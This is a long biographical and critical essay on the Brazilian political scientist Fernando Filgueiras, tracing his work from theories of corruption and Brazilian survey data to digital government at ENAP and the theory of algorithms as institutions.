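# Fernando Filgueiras: career and work of a Brazilian political scientist, from corruption research to AI governance

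## Education and research on corruption, to 2014

Fernando de Barros Filgueiras is a Brazilian political scientist. He spent the first decade of his career on the theory of political corruption. He then turned to digital government, which is the use of digital technology to run the state and deliver public services, and later to the governance of algorithms. He is a professor at the Federal University of Goiás. Since July 2024 he has also been a director at Brazil's Ministry of Education, where he has worked on guidance for the use of AI.

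Filgueiras studies both corruption and AI through the idea of an institution, a lasting set of rules and norms, formal or informal, that shapes what people may do and expect of one another. In his research on corruption, he asks why people break rules that they claim to respect, and what happens when citizens' habits come to differ from the state's written rules. He later came to study algorithms as institutions too, because an algorithm that helps decide who receives a public benefit also sets rules for people. This change seems to have come from his job directing research at the federal government's school for public servants, which he began in 2016.

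The dates below come from the CV that the ministry last updated on 13 January 2026, gov.br's *Fernando de Barros Filgueiras* (2026).

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| No year in the CV | Degree in social sciences | Federal University of Juiz de Fora, a public university in the state of Minas Gerais |
| 2003 | Master's in political science | Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), in the state capital, Belo Horizonte |
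| 2007 | Doctorate in political science | University Research Institute of Rio de Janeiro (IUPERJ), a graduate school of social science |
| March 2009 to February 2022 | Professor | UFMG |
| April 2014 to March 2016 | Director, Faculty of Philosophy and Human Sciences | UFMG |
| March 2016 to December 2018 | Director of Research and Graduate Studies | National School of Public Administration (ENAP), the federal school for public servants |
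| January 2019 to July 2020 | Visiting professor | Getulio Vargas Foundation, a private centre of teaching and research |
| From February 2022 | Professor | Federal University of Goiás (UFG), a public university in central Brazil |
| July 2024 to December 2025 | Director of Strategic Information and Innovation | Ministry of Education, the federal ministry for schools and universities |
| From December 2025 | Director of Innovation, Digital Strategy and Knowledge | Ministry of Education |

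The CV gives no title or supervisor for his doctoral thesis, so his thinking in those years can only be inferred from what he published around that time. Between the doctorate and the professorship, he was an associate researcher at UFMG's Centro de Referência do Interesse Público (CRIP), a research centre on the public interest, according to his author's note in *Comunicação política e corrupção* (2008). The centre's opinion surveys later supplied most of his data.

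### Corruption as an institutional pathology

Filgueiras defended his master's dissertation, *Teoria Política da Corrupção*, at UFMG on 11 July 2003. Marta Maria Assumpção Rodrigues supervised it, and the examiners were Bruno Reis of UFMG and José Eisenberg of IUPERJ, where Filgueiras went next. The dissertation is theoretical and contains no original data. In it, he examines what political thinkers since Aristotle have meant by corruption and finds that their definitions share the idea of private interests taking precedence over public ones. He uses this definition of political corruption in his early work, adding that the ethical standards of a political community determine what counts as a public interest.

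Filgueiras takes from Aristotle the test of whose interest a government serves. Monarchy, aristocracy and the rule of the many for the common good are sound forms. Their corrupt counterparts, in which rulers serve themselves, are tyranny, oligarchy and what Aristotle called democracy. Citizens keep to the common good by taking part in public affairs, which Aristotle thought they could do only if they were free from material need, a concern of the household. Polybius turned this classification into a cycle. He compared corruption to rust in iron and woodworm in timber because it starts from within. A good king's heirs, who never knew the hardships that made people trust their father, give way to appetite.

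Filgueiras keeps the ancients' claim that laws hold only while shared customs support them. This claim is hard to apply to large commercial societies, where nobody can expect citizens to be selfless. To address this, he draws on Montesquieu and above all on Tocqueville, who thought that people with private interests could still sustain public institutions if local public life had taught them to understand those interests broadly.

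He then criticizes three modern accounts of corruption. He argues, in much the same way each time, that their supporters accept the common definition but have no adequate idea of where the public interest comes from.

Filgueiras describes legal positivists as holding that valid law embodies the public interest, so that a corrupt act is only a breach of the law. The jurist Hans Kelsen, himself a positivist, accepted that a legal order is effective only if people consent to it. Filgueiras argues that people must then share some interest before any law exists, so the law cannot be the source of that interest.

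Structural-functionalists treat society as a system of parts, each with a function. Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist, argued that corruption results when a country modernises faster than its political institutions develop. He judged institutions by their adaptability, complexity, independence from particular social groups and internal cohesion. Where institutions lack these qualities, he argued, groups with new wealth buy their way into politics. Some members of this school thought corruption could even help a poor country. In 1967 Joseph Nye weighed its benefits, private capital formation and a way round red tape, against its harms, capital flight, coups and lost legitimacy. Filgueiras replies that these authors never clearly define the public interest or ask whether institutions are enough to realise it.

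Public choice theorists apply economic reasoning to politics and assume that officials maximise their own gain. An official with a monopoly over permits or contracts can charge for them, and citizens know too little about his dealings to stop him. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman and others therefore recommend breaking up state monopolies and moving activities to the market. In Filgueiras's view, this approach reduces the public interest to a set of private interests stabilised by coercion and leaves out the values people share.

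Filgueiras proposes treating corruption as an "institutional pathology", a gap between how state institutions work and how the underlying political community holds together. In his view, corruption grows when institutions fail to make decisions transparent and effective, and when citizens no longer share the values that make them willing to obey the rules. His closing definition covers any social actor, official or not, who seeks personal advantage in violation of norms that society accepts as legitimate.

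Filgueiras's criticism is more convincing than his alternative. If corruption exists only in relation to accepted norms, it is hard to say what is corrupt in a society that disagrees about its norms, or in one where most people have come to accept bribery. He also offers no way to measure the gap he describes. He ends by calling corruption a function of a society's values and political culture, which is rather close to the cultural explanations of Brazilian corruption that he soon argued against.

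Over the next few years he worked on the moral side of the theory. In *Concepções éticas e três mundos da corrupção* (2005) he argued that analysts should look at how political actors justify the boundary between public and private, rather than take the liberal version of it as natural. In *A corrupção do Estado* he concluded that controlling corruption requires both institutional checks and civic education. His book *Corrupção, democracia e legitimidade*, published by UFMG's press in 2008, treated corruption as a matter of moral judgement. He argued there that calling a politician corrupt means measuring him against expectations of good government that citizens have worked out through public debate. He drew on the book in *Sociedade civil e controle social da corrupção* (2011) to argue that corruption erodes the basic rules and procedures of democracy as well as having an economic cost.

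### Why Brazilians tolerate what they condemn

Filgueiras applies these ideas to Brazil most fully in *A tolerância à corrupção no Brasil* (2009), an article in the journal *Opinião Pública*. He starts from the popular belief that the typical Brazilian is naturally a little dishonest, and argues that some of the country's best-known social thinkers have given this belief a respectable form.

He mainly criticises the theory of patrimonialism, the habit among officials of treating public office as private property. Raymundo Faoro, the theory's chief Brazilian exponent, traced it to Portugal, where a privileged class established itself in the royal bureaucracy and lived off the rest of society. Filgueiras answers that Brazil today has no system of traditional authority to legitimise such rule, and that corrupt practices do not come from state power alone. Sérgio Buarque de Holanda had looked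 for the source in society, in a family-centred culture where personal ties override impersonal rules. Filgueiras objects that this leaves no room for change and risks making corruption look natural. He makes a similar complaint about the anthropologist Roberto DaMatta, whose studies of the *jeitinho* (the knack of getting round a rule) still, he thinks, portray the Brazilian as a rogue by character. The theory of patrimonialism also influenced reformers, who from the 1930s tried to cure corruption by modernising the administration and paid little attention to practices in society at large.

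Filgueiras bases his explanation on informal norms rather than character. These norms turn practices that people find degrading into everyday ones that they tolerate. To explain how, he draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to distinguish two kinds of moral judgement. Judgements of value set standards of excellence, such as honesty, decorum and the performance of civic duties. Judgements of necessity concern people's ability to meet their needs in ordinary life. A person can sincerely agree that politicians and citizens should be honest and still join a corrupt scheme when money or family is at stake. Filgueiras also takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that people act largely on dispositions they have learned without noticing, so they need not be consciously hypocritical.

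He therefore distinguishes three levels of corruption. Corruption is controlled where practice matches values, but he thinks no real society reaches this ideal, which would require something close to autocracy. It is tolerated where people agree on the values but do not live by them, which he considers the usual state of modern democracies. It becomes endemic where the shared values have disappeared. He calls tolerated corruption "normal" only in a sociological sense, and insists that the state must still fight and punish it.

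His evidence comes from a CRIP survey, for which the polling firm Vox Populi interviewed 2,421 people over 16 across Brazil between 10 and 16 May 2008. The firm stratified the sample by region and set quotas for gender, age, schooling, family income, employment and type of household location. Filgueiras reports a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That figure calls for some caution because quota sampling does not select respondents at random.

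Respondents rated eight acts on a scale from 0 (no corruption) to 10 (a great deal). The average was 9.25 for a police officer who uses his power to extract money, 9.08 for a politician who takes money to favour a company in a tender, and 8.43 for paying an official to issue a document faster. The lowest, for occupying and exploiting government land, was still 7.94. Respondents also gave their opinion of a series of statements, nine of which excuse corruption or treat it as unavoidable:

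| Statement, in summary | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is relative and depends on the situation | 48 | 38 |
| Anyone can be corrupted, given the price or the pressure | 39 | 51 |
| Evading a tax that is too high may be a little wrong but is not corrupt | 36 | 49 |
| There is no way to do politics without a little corruption | 31 | 59 |
| It is silly to stay out of a corrupt scheme, because someone else will join | 30 | 60 |
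| A little corruption does no harm if it helps someone very poor | 26 | 62 |
| A person in need may accept benefits from a politician in return for a vote | 26 | 62 |
| It is right to do something a little corrupt to protect one's family | 25 | 61 |
| Giving an officer money to escape a fine is not really corrupt | 24 | 66 |

Filgueiras reads the two sets of answers as a contradiction between moral norms and social practice. In his view, Brazilians know what public morality requires but tolerate breaches of it out of need.

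The figures also fit a plainer reading, in which most Brazilians reject corruption in practice as well as in principle and a minority does not. More people rejected than accepted eight of the nine statements. Filgueiras compares results for the whole sample and does not match each person's two sets of answers, so he cannot show how many people hold both views. Some must, because even if everyone else had rated police extortion a ten, the 24% who excused the bribed officer would have needed to average nearly seven to produce the overall figure of 9.25. The same arithmetic allows that group an average as low as 3.5 for paying an official to speed up a document, which is closer to the act they excused. It is also unclear whether holding both views is a contradiction. Most of the acts that respondents rated involve people with power or money, while several of the statements involve people in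 need, and someone might judge the two differently on reflection.

If need drives tolerance, poorer respondents should be more tolerant, but the article does not compare respondents by income on the nine statements. On a separate question, about how much corruption respondents saw in various institutions and groups, Filgueiras found no significant correlation with income, education or gender.

Some of his supporting claims fit the tables poorly. He writes that Brazilians identify the public interest with the state and so notice corruption mainly among officials. But 41.7% of those who answered called the public interest everyone's responsibility, while only 23.8% said it was for the state to resolve. He also writes that the institutions with above-average scores for corruption are public ones, but football clubs (7.15), businessmen (7.53) and the richest people (8.02) all scored above the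 average of 6.80.

The survey gives good support to Filgueiras's claim that Brazilians do not lack a sense of public morality. Respondents condemned these acts heavily, although 55% agreed that honesty and corruption are qualities a person is born with. His other claim, that everyday need creates the tolerance, is plausible but untested. He notes that he has no international comparison and no data over time.

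### Accountability and the limits of reform

A second round of the survey, in July 2009, had 2,400 respondents. Filgueiras and three UFMG students used it in *Corrupção, cultura política e reformas no Brasil* (2010). Unlike the 2008 results, these separate full from partial agreement. The share of respondents who fully agreed ranged from 9% to 16% across the nine statements, so firm tolerance of corruption was probably rarer than the 2008 totals suggest.

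The same article shifts the argument from citizens' attitudes to the way the state applies its rules. Filgueiras and colleagues warn that a cultural and moralistic view of corruption can hide real progress in public management, and they treat corruption mainly as an institutional problem. They add a CRIP survey of 1,115 federal civil servants, carried out with the Comptroller General's office, the federal government's internal watchdog. In the survey, 74.8% associated the public interest with society and not with the state, and the article presents this as a sign of democratic values in the civil service. But 62% said that their colleagues did not apply administrative rules equally, and 22.6% said that someone had tried to bribe them. The survey is thin evidence of progress because it records only officials' own opinions at a single date.

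In 2009 Filgueiras argued that citizens who tolerate corruption watch their institutions less closely and so weaken accountability, the duty of those who hold public power to explain their acts and face consequences for them. In *Controle da corrupção e burocracia da linha de frente* (2011), he and the political scientist Ana Luiza Melo Aranha turn to the state. They argue that Brazil's administrative reforms concentrated on senior officials and had little effect on the middle and lower ranks, including the frontline staff who deal directly with the public. Bribery between these officials and ordinary citizens therefore remained common, and people saw no improvement in accountability. The argument offers an explanation of how controls could improve while the public's impression of the state did not, which the theory of tolerance leaves unclear. The two also contributed a chapter on public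 ethics and corruption to a 2011 volume from the Fundação Konrad Adenauer, a German political foundation with an office in Brazil.

His other main collaborator in these years was Leonardo Avritzer, a political scientist at UFMG. In *Corrupção e controles democráticos no Brasil*, a paper for Ipea, a Brazilian government research institute, and the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, they report that 73% of Brazilians considered corruption very serious and another 24% serious. They argue that corruption affects governments' legitimacy and capacity to govern, well beyond the taking of undue advantage that the legal definition covers. In a press article of March 2012, *Cenas de ilicitude explícita*, Avritzer said that Brazilians had once tolerated the politician who "steals but gets things done" and now wanted the government and the political system to deal with corruption.

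That year the two men published an edited volume, *Corrupção e Sistema Político no Brasil*, with nine chapters on public opinion and on the bodies that investigate and control corruption. Rafael Ilha Pinto's 2014 review summarises a chapter by Rachel Meneguello. Using opinion surveys, she found that repeated scandals had not affected how Brazilians voted, and described an unclear relationship between their moral judgements and their political behaviour. Her findings give some support to Filgueiras's tolerance thesis, though voters may have reasons for their choices unrelated to tolerance.

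Filgueiras's own chapter is about transparency. By Pinto's account, he argues that managerial reforms made government actions and spending much more visible and so exposed more wrongdoing, while the state remained poor at punishing it. He calls the result a "politics of scandal". He proposes a broader principle of publicity, in which civil society helps control corruption and does not depend only on what the bureaucracy discloses.

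## Research management at ENAP and the turn to digital government, 2014 to 2021

In April 2014, Filgueiras became director of UFMG's Faculty of Philosophy and Human Sciences. He left in March 2016 to direct research and graduate studies at ENAP in Brasília, according to his CV on gov.br. He held that post until December 2018, and during those years his main subject changed from corruption to digital government.

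Filgueiras turned to digital government gradually. In 2015 he wrote a conference paper on Brazil's system for holding officials to account. In 2016 he co-edited *Democracia Digital*, published by UFMG's press, and contributed a chapter on Brazil's transparency policy. He had already written about transparency as a way of controlling corruption, and by 2016 much of government transparency depended on technology. The federal government had opened a transparency portal in 2004 and an open data portal in 2012.

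Filgueiras's CV and author biographies do not explain why he turned to digital government, so any link to his corruption research is an inference. His writing gives that inference some support, since he had explained Brazilians' tolerance of corruption by informal norms and suggested in 2019 that informal rules inside public bodies affect which services go online. But his job at ENAP may have mattered more, because it gave him a large new set of data on federal services.

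### Reform without coordination

*Going beyond management*, his 2018 article in *Revista de Administração Pública*, is about reform of the Brazilian state and hardly mentions technology. The journal received it on 21 March 2016, the month he joined ENAP, and accepted it in January 2018. He had probably worked out most of the argument before he took the job, although he must have revised the article later because it cites work from 2017.

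Filgueiras starts from the paradox that Brazilian public administration had improved in many small ways since a major reform in 1995, yet the public intensely mistrusted it. The reformers had followed New Public Management, a school that brings private-sector methods such as performance targets and competition between agencies into government. Filgueiras accepts that this made the state more efficient, but objects that the approach treats citizens as customers and management as separate from politics.

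Filgueiras prefers what he calls democratic governance, which combines a state able to carry out its policies, citizen participation in decisions, transparency, and accountability. He distinguishes transparency from accountability because making information public does not hold officials to account unless institutions can also judge and punish them.

In his account, Brazil made progress on all of these after the 1988 constitution. Governments set up participatory budgets and policy councils, new laws strengthened the bodies that fight corruption, and the Lula government raised salaries and created specialised careers in the civil service. But nobody coordinated the changes. The control agencies competed for public approval, and their controls left managers less room to innovate. Some federal bodies became "islands of excellence", but, as he and Aranha had argued in 2011, reform hardly reached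 the frontline. Reform had gone on quietly inside the bureaucracy without becoming a political programme. He argues that after the mass protests of June 2013 and the political crisis that followed, this "silenced" change, as the title calls it, was in danger of stopping.

The article is theoretical and has no data of its own. Filgueiras does not compare well-coordinated reforms with badly coordinated ones, so it is unclear whether better coordination would have restored trust. His earlier idea of a "politics of scandal" also suggests a different explanation, in which people lose confidence even while the administration improves.

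### The survey of federal services

At ENAP, Filgueiras was responsible for research and *stricto sensu* graduate studies, the Brazilian term for master's and doctoral programmes. ENAP's *Catálogo de Cursos 2017* lists two professional master's degrees, in governance and development and in public policy and development. Other directors ran the short courses and the training for particular careers. He also edited the school's series of research reports, which included Fernandes, Palotti and Camões's *Escolas de governo* (2017), a study of government schools. He remained connected with ENAP after his directorship, and the *Plano estratégico MPGD*, a later plan for the master's in governance and development, lists him among the permanent teaching staff with a joint affiliation to UFG.

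A survey of federal public services shaped his later research more than any other project. The government had adopted a digital strategy for 2016 to 2019, which the OECD's *Digital Government Review of Brazil* describes as an attempt to shift from e-government to digital government. A decree of December 2016 created a single online platform where citizens could request and follow services, but the government had no full list of the services it provided. The Ministry of Planning therefore coordinated the survey, which ENAP carried out during 2017.

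Filgueiras signed the foreword to ENAP's *Pesquisa sobre Serviços Públicos de Atendimento do Governo Federal* (2018), which reported the results. His colleagues Flávio Cireno, who headed ENAP's data science unit, and Pedro Palotti, its data coordinator, handled the data. Both had doctorates in political science. To count as a service, an activity had to follow set rules, involve contact with an identifiable person or organisation, and end by securing a right or fulfilling a duty. This excluded street lighting, which serves everyone at once, and internal work such as maintaining an agency's computers.

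ENAP planned a complete census of services but gave it up because officials had very different notions of what a service was. The final list had 1,740 services from 85 organisations. The survey excluded federal universities, technical institutes and state-owned companies, and another 14 organisations did not complete it. A later phase covered education, and according to *Quase mil novos serviços educacionais passam a integrar portal federal* (2019), it brought the government's services portal to more than 2,800 entries.

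The researchers sorted the services into five stages:

| Stage | What the user can do | Share of services (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything happens in person | 15.6 |
| Informational | Read about the service online, but obtain it in person | 8.8 |
| Partial | Complete at least one step online | 44.1 |
| Digital | Do everything online, with officials processing the request | 24.0 |
| Self-service | Get a quick answer from a fully automated system | 7.4 |

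Users could go to a counter for 58.2% of the services and use a mobile app for only 2.3%. For three-quarters of the services, the organisation had no way to measure user satisfaction.

These figures date from early in a rapid shift to digital services. Luis Felipe Monteiro, then Brazil's secretary of digital government, wrote in *Scaling digital* that 311 services became fully digital in the first half of 2019, three times as many as in all of 2018. For ENAP's *Avaliação da gestão da qualidade de serviços públicos*, researchers also used the list in 2018 to study the quality of 289 services.

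### Which services went online first

In *Digital Transformation and Public Service Delivery in Brazil* (2019), Filgueiras, Cireno and Palotti used the survey to examine why some services were digital and others were not. They argue that the answer depends partly on officials, who choose what to do with the available technology. They counted the digital and self-service stages as "digital" and the other three as "not digital". They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a service changes its odds of being digital when the other features stay the same. The odds are the probability that a service is digital divided by the probability that it is not.

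The table gives some of the larger effects, all of them statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Feature of the service | Odds of being digital, relative to services without the feature |
|---|---|
| Deals with taxes, contributions or reduced rates | 3.37 times |
| Policy area: justice and public security | 3.03 times |
| Policy area: transport | 2.05 times |
| Policy area: health | 2.03 times |
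| Gives access to benefits | 0.53 times |
| Grants licences, permits or certificates | 0.51 times |
| Charges a fee | 0.44 times |
| Policy area: pensions | 0.36 times |
| Policy area: human rights | 0.34 times |
| Policy area: industry | 0.32 times |
| Offers individual assistance or counselling | 0.19 times |

The model classified 83.1% of services correctly, a moderate improvement on the about 70% it would have got right by labelling every service "not digital".

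Neither an organisation's capacity, meaning how professional its staff were, nor its autonomy from political interference had a significant effect. Filgueiras and colleagues conclude that managers' preferences mattered more. In their view, the government put tax services first because it wanted to collect revenue and process debts, and budget cuts strengthened that motive. They think managers held back services that charged fees because the fees were income for their organisations. They argue that the outcome favours tax collection over social policies.

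The pattern for tax services is clear, but this explanation is weaker. The model does not measure what managers wanted, so the authors infer preferences from results. It also leaves out how many people use each service. In ENAP's report, 41% of the self-service offerings for individuals had a potential public of more than five million, while at every other stage the most common size was 24,000 or fewer. A government that simply wanted to help the most people, or to save the most staff time, might also have begun with taxes, and counselling may be offline mainly because it is hard to automate.

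The claim about social policy is only partly right. Pensions, benefits and human rights lagged, but health services had about twice the odds of being digital, and education showed no significant difference. The later statement that officials chose to digitise services that required payment also contradicts the paper's own result on fees.

There may be an error in the results on how users prove their identity. In the regression, asking for an original document raises the odds that a service is digital more than fivefold, while asking for a digital signature roughly halves them. ENAP's simpler tables show the opposite. Original documents were less common at the more digital stages, while digital signatures rose from 4.6% of partly digital services to 24% of self-service ones. A mistake in coding or labelling seems more likely than a reversal caused by controlling for other features.

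The 2019 article returns to the argument of *Going beyond management* with much better evidence. Filgueiras again describes reform as a series of small, uncoordinated steps, and now shows how uneven they were. The remedy is also similar. ENAP's report recommends central decisions about which services to redesign and digitise, along with training and budget incentives for the organisations that run them. In the article, he and his colleagues add that the centre must negotiate with these organisations and involve users. They are less clear about how much uniformity to expect. They conclude that a comprehensive and homogeneous strategy is not feasible, but soon afterwards call for policies that would make digitisation homogeneous.

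### A book with Virgílio Almeida

Filgueiras was at the Getulio Vargas Foundation from January 2019 to July 2020. The ministry's CV lists him as a visiting professor there, while the biography in his next book describes him as Professor of Public Policy at its School of Public Policy. Both can be true, since the CV shows he kept his UFMG professorship throughout.

He wrote that book with Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor of computer science at UFMG. Almeida was Brazil's national secretary for information technology policies from 2011 to 2015 and chaired the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee from 2011 to 2016. In 2014 he also chaired NETmundial, an international conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discussed the future of internet governance.

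Filgueiras and Almeida's *Governance for the Digital World* (2020) is a short theoretical book subtitled *Neither More State nor More Market*. Its central question is how society can create institutions that govern the digital world for the common benefit. Filgueiras and Almeida devote one chapter to digital technologies for governance and another to governance for digital technologies.

The first of these continues Filgueiras's work at ENAP. When a government puts its services online, it gathers data about citizens and begins to resemble a platform company. The anthropologist Rafael Evangelista (2021), who reviewed the book, notes that the same data can both help people obtain their rights and help the state watch them. Governments also use automated systems to make decisions, and people who depend on social protection suffer most when those systems go wrong.

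Governing the technology is a different problem because a few companies and countries control most of it. Filgueiras and Almeida treat the digital world as a commons, a shared resource that many people help produce and that selfish use can damage. They compare it to the natural environment, with knowledge and information in place of ecosystems and disinformation as a kind of pollution.

The comparison helps explain the subtitle. According to Evangelista, the authors reject "more market" because platforms already hold enough data to predict and change people's behaviour, and regulating them lightly threatens liberal democracy. They reject "more state" because a government with the same power could also violate democratic rights.

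They propose an international polycentric system, in which many bodies at different levels make overlapping decisions and none has central authority. It would bring together governments, companies and civil society. They do not think it is enough to give each group a seat, because the groups have very unequal resources, so they examine in some detail the conditions under which the groups can really collaborate. Evangelista considers the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee a successful example of shared governance and credits it with an important part in Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights.

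In the book, Filgueiras and Almeida argue that publishing an algorithm's code would achieve little, because some systems change as they learn and even specialists struggle to follow the many layers of software. They want those responsible for a system to disclose where its data came from and which variables it uses, and to explain why it reached a particular decision. Independent bodies would supervise them. A social media user could then find out, for example, why a platform had recommended a video.

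The book is theoretical, so it is hard to judge whether such arrangements would work. In a separate essay, Almeida complains that researchers have rarely evaluated digital governance policies systematically. He suggests judging a policy by how much it reduces the problem it addresses, what it costs and whether its net benefits exceed those of the alternatives. The book's proposals still need this kind of evaluation.

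Evangelista's review is mostly favourable, but he raises one serious difficulty. He writes that technology companies in the European Union fund many of the civil society organisations that ought to be watching them, and that some of these organisations lobby for the companies. He notes that Filgueiras and Almeida do not address this problem specifically. It is a particular danger for a polycentric system, which relies on its participants to check one another. If a company funds several of the participating groups, adding more forums could increase its influence. Rules on disclosing funding would help, but small independent groups would still struggle to take part in as many forums as a large company can.

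## Algorithms as institutions: the work at Goiás from 2022

Filgueiras's CV dates his professorship at UFG from February 2022, but the byline of his *Inteligencia Artificial en la administración pública* lists him there in March 2021. He may have worked at Goiás for a year before he formally left UFMG.

He has held several other academic posts alongside this one. His biography on the website of ICEGOV, a conference on electronic government, lists him as a professor in ENAP's doctoral programme in public policy, a researcher at the National Institute of Science and Technology on digital democracy (at the Federal University of Bahia), and an affiliate of the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University in the United States. The workshop's founders, Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, studied how people make rules to govern what they share. Filgueiras later studied Brazilian municipalities using a method that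 Elinor Ostrom helped develop.

### Ambiguity in government AI

The Spanish article of March 2021 is a parallel version of Filgueiras's *New Pythias of public administration*, which appeared online that April and in the 2022 volume of *AI & Society*. In both, he asks why government decisions remain ambiguous even when an AI system makes them.

The Pythia was the priestess at Delphi whom Greek rulers consulted about the future. In Filgueiras's telling, the Athenian leader Themistocles received a discouraging prophecy before the battle of Salamis, asked again and got an obscure answer. A man called Timon interpreted it, and Themistocles fought and won. In Herodotus, the source of the story, Timon only advised the Athenian envoys to ask a second time. The professional interpreters opposed fighting at sea, but the Athenians preferred Themistocles's reading. This version suits Filgueiras's argument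 even better, because the decision came out of a political debate about what the prophecy meant.

His argument depends on political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's distinction between two ways of deciding. People who follow a logic of consequences compare the benefits and drawbacks of each option, while those who follow a logic of appropriateness ask what someone in their position ought to do, given shared rules and values. Filgueiras argues that governments adopt AI for its consequences, often to save money, but citizens judge the results by whether they are appropriate, so an efficient system can still seem illegitimate.

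He thinks the way governments design these systems adds to the problem. Officials often define policy problems badly, and their training differs from that of the data analysts, so a system may address a slightly different problem from the one the government has. Designers also settle questions of value before anyone uses the system, such as whether a program for selecting candidates should consider race or gender.

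One of his examples is the grading of A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, in 2020. Officials had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to set the grades that university places depended on. The public protested and demanded an apology. The case shows the two logics in conflict, but the algorithm was a statistical formula that relied heavily on schools' past results. It did not learn in the way Filgueiras's definition of AI requires, so the conflict is probably not specific to AI.

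Filgueiras wants governments to create institutions that reconcile the two logics. These institutions would involve citizens and other interested groups in designing systems, set rules for the use of data, and test whether a system has the right objective and representative data. As in the 2020 book, he would rather have officials justify their decisions than open up the whole "black box". He also argues that accountability is difficult because an AI system can make a decision but is not a person who can answer for it, and the public bodies that judge officials may not understand the technology well enough to judge its use.

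The article is a literature review with no case study. Its main weakness is that Filgueiras uses "ambiguity" for several different things. When a system refuses someone a benefit, its answer is clear, and the dispute is about whether that answer is fair, which better interpretation would not settle. He also does not explain what a government should do when the cheaper system is less fair.

### What makes an algorithm an institution

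In the same article, Filgueiras writes that AI systems are gradually taking an institutional place in public administration. He developed this idea with Almeida, his co-author on the 2020 book, and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, a political scientist at UFMG. They study algorithms as institutions that set rules for behaviour, an approach they call algorithmic institutionalism.

The three published an article on the subject in 2022 and a book, *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, in December 2023. In a passage from the article that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Institutions* (2022), they observe that algorithms often determine who gets a job, a benefit or a visa, and what news people see. The book applies the theory to public security, government platforms and recommendation systems.

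They use March and Olsen's definition of an institution, which Almeida quotes as a "relatively enduring collection of rules and organized practices" in slides put online by CAIML, a research centre in Vienna. Such rules remain when personnel change and do not depend on any one person's preferences. They give some people authority to decide and make everyone's behaviour more predictable.

Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida argue that many algorithms work in the same way. People create them, often to solve a common problem. An algorithm then permits some actions and prevents others, and people adjust their behaviour to it. Their behaviour becomes data, which may in turn change how the algorithm works. In the book's *Introduction* (2023), they say that algorithms count as institutions to the extent that they frame people's interactions and encourage or restrict behaviour, with effects on society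 as a whole. This condition excludes a program that merely sorts a list of names alphabetically.

Recommendation systems, one of the book's three cases, illustrate the argument. To hold its users' attention, a company designs a system that ranks videos or posts by how likely each user is to watch or read them. Users still choose, but mostly from the top few items, and each choice helps determine what the system offers next. People who publish on the platform learn what it promotes and produce more of it. If provocative or false material holds attention best, political campaigners have a reason to supply it, and the company's ranking rule then affects what a whole society argues about.

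The theory also offers a reason why such a system is hard to reform. According to a passage from the book quoted in *Algocracy, Algorithmic Institutionalism, Digital Rationality and Risks to Democracy* (Cantarini, 2024), hate speech and disinformation continue even after regulators add new controls, because they are part of how the platforms' algorithms and business model work. Institutional theorists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make later change difficult.

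The evidence that recommendation systems change users' opinions is weaker. The authors cite a 2023 study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, which found that most of what American Facebook users saw came from like-minded sources. But when the researchers cut this content by about a third for some users during the 2020 election campaign, they found no measurable change in political attitudes. Recommendation systems may therefore control what people see but affect their beliefs less than the authors suggest.

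### Written laws and democratic control

The legal scholar Edesio Fernandes (2024) explains in *Book Review- Algorithmic Institutionalism* that, according to the book, algorithms create rights, obligations and responsibilities as laws do, but mostly without going through democratic decision-making.

Algorithms also differ from laws in how they are applied and changed. A legislature publishes a law, officials and courts interpret it, and people can break it and defend themselves afterwards. An algorithm usually applies its rule at once, often to people who do not know that it exists. A jobseeker, for example, cannot answer an advertisement that a platform never displayed. A system that learns from data can also change its rule without anyone deciding to amend it.

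Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida argue that algorithmic decisions usually lack the authorisation and accountability that make power legitimate in a democracy. Authorisation means that the political community has agreed to give someone the power to decide. People accept algorithms because they expect good results, so the companies and agencies that run them avoid the demands that democracies place on other powerful institutions.

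Filgueiras and his co-authors want societies to debate which algorithmic decisions are legitimate, and then to bring algorithms into line with values such as participation, equality, pluralism and liberty. In 2025 they described accountability as the key to doing this. They reject both company self-regulation and concentrated state power, and would give oversight to a cross-border network of different institutions that includes ordinary citizens affected by high-risk systems. The proposal is close to the polycentric system in the 2020 book, and Evangelista's objection about company funding applies to both.

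The authors are encouraged that other institutions have become more democratic over time. But the comparison is limited, because people who demanded the vote were pressuring their own governments, while many users of a large platform live outside the country that has the most power over it.

### Are algorithms really institutions?

Paola Cantarini, a Brazilian lawyer and philosopher, has made the most serious criticism of the theory. She points out that institutions such as marriage, the Church and the law influence people who have internalised their values. She doubts that people can internalise the values of an opaque system, especially if they do not know it is affecting them. She also questions whether machine-learning systems are stable enough to fit March and Olsen's definition, since their outputs vary. She suggests it may be more accurate to say that algorithms are being institutionalised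 than that they are already institutions.

Her point about opacity is only partly convincing. People can learn to live with rules they cannot see, as video-makers do when they work out what a recommendation system rewards. Her point applies better to hidden systems, such as a program that rejects job applications without the applicants' knowledge, because the people it controls learn no rules from it.

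The point about stability is harder to answer. In a recommendation system, the company's aim of holding attention lasts, while the calculations keep changing. One could conclude that the company is the institution and the algorithm is just one of its tools.

Fabio Kon, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, reviewed *Política dos algoritmos*, a Portuguese-language book by Filgueiras and his co-authors, in Pesquisa FAPESP (2026). By his account, they reject both the view that algorithms are living, autonomous agents and the view that they are neutral tools. They see algorithms as structures that shape people's actions and also as a form of agency.

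This is a good reply to anyone who thinks algorithms are neutral, but a tool can embody values and still belong to the institution that uses it. The authors have a better answer in their idea of nested institutions, in which a platform is a broad institution that contains narrower algorithmic ones. Similarly, a court is part of a state and is still an institution in its own right. But a court has judges who can explain its decisions, whereas only the company or agency behind an algorithm can explain what the algorithm decides. For accountability, it may be safer to treat the organisation as the institution, even if the algorithm is useful to study separately.

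Filgueiras and Cantarini disagree partly about words. Filgueiras himself described a gradual process in 2021, and she accepts that the answer depends on how one defines an institution.

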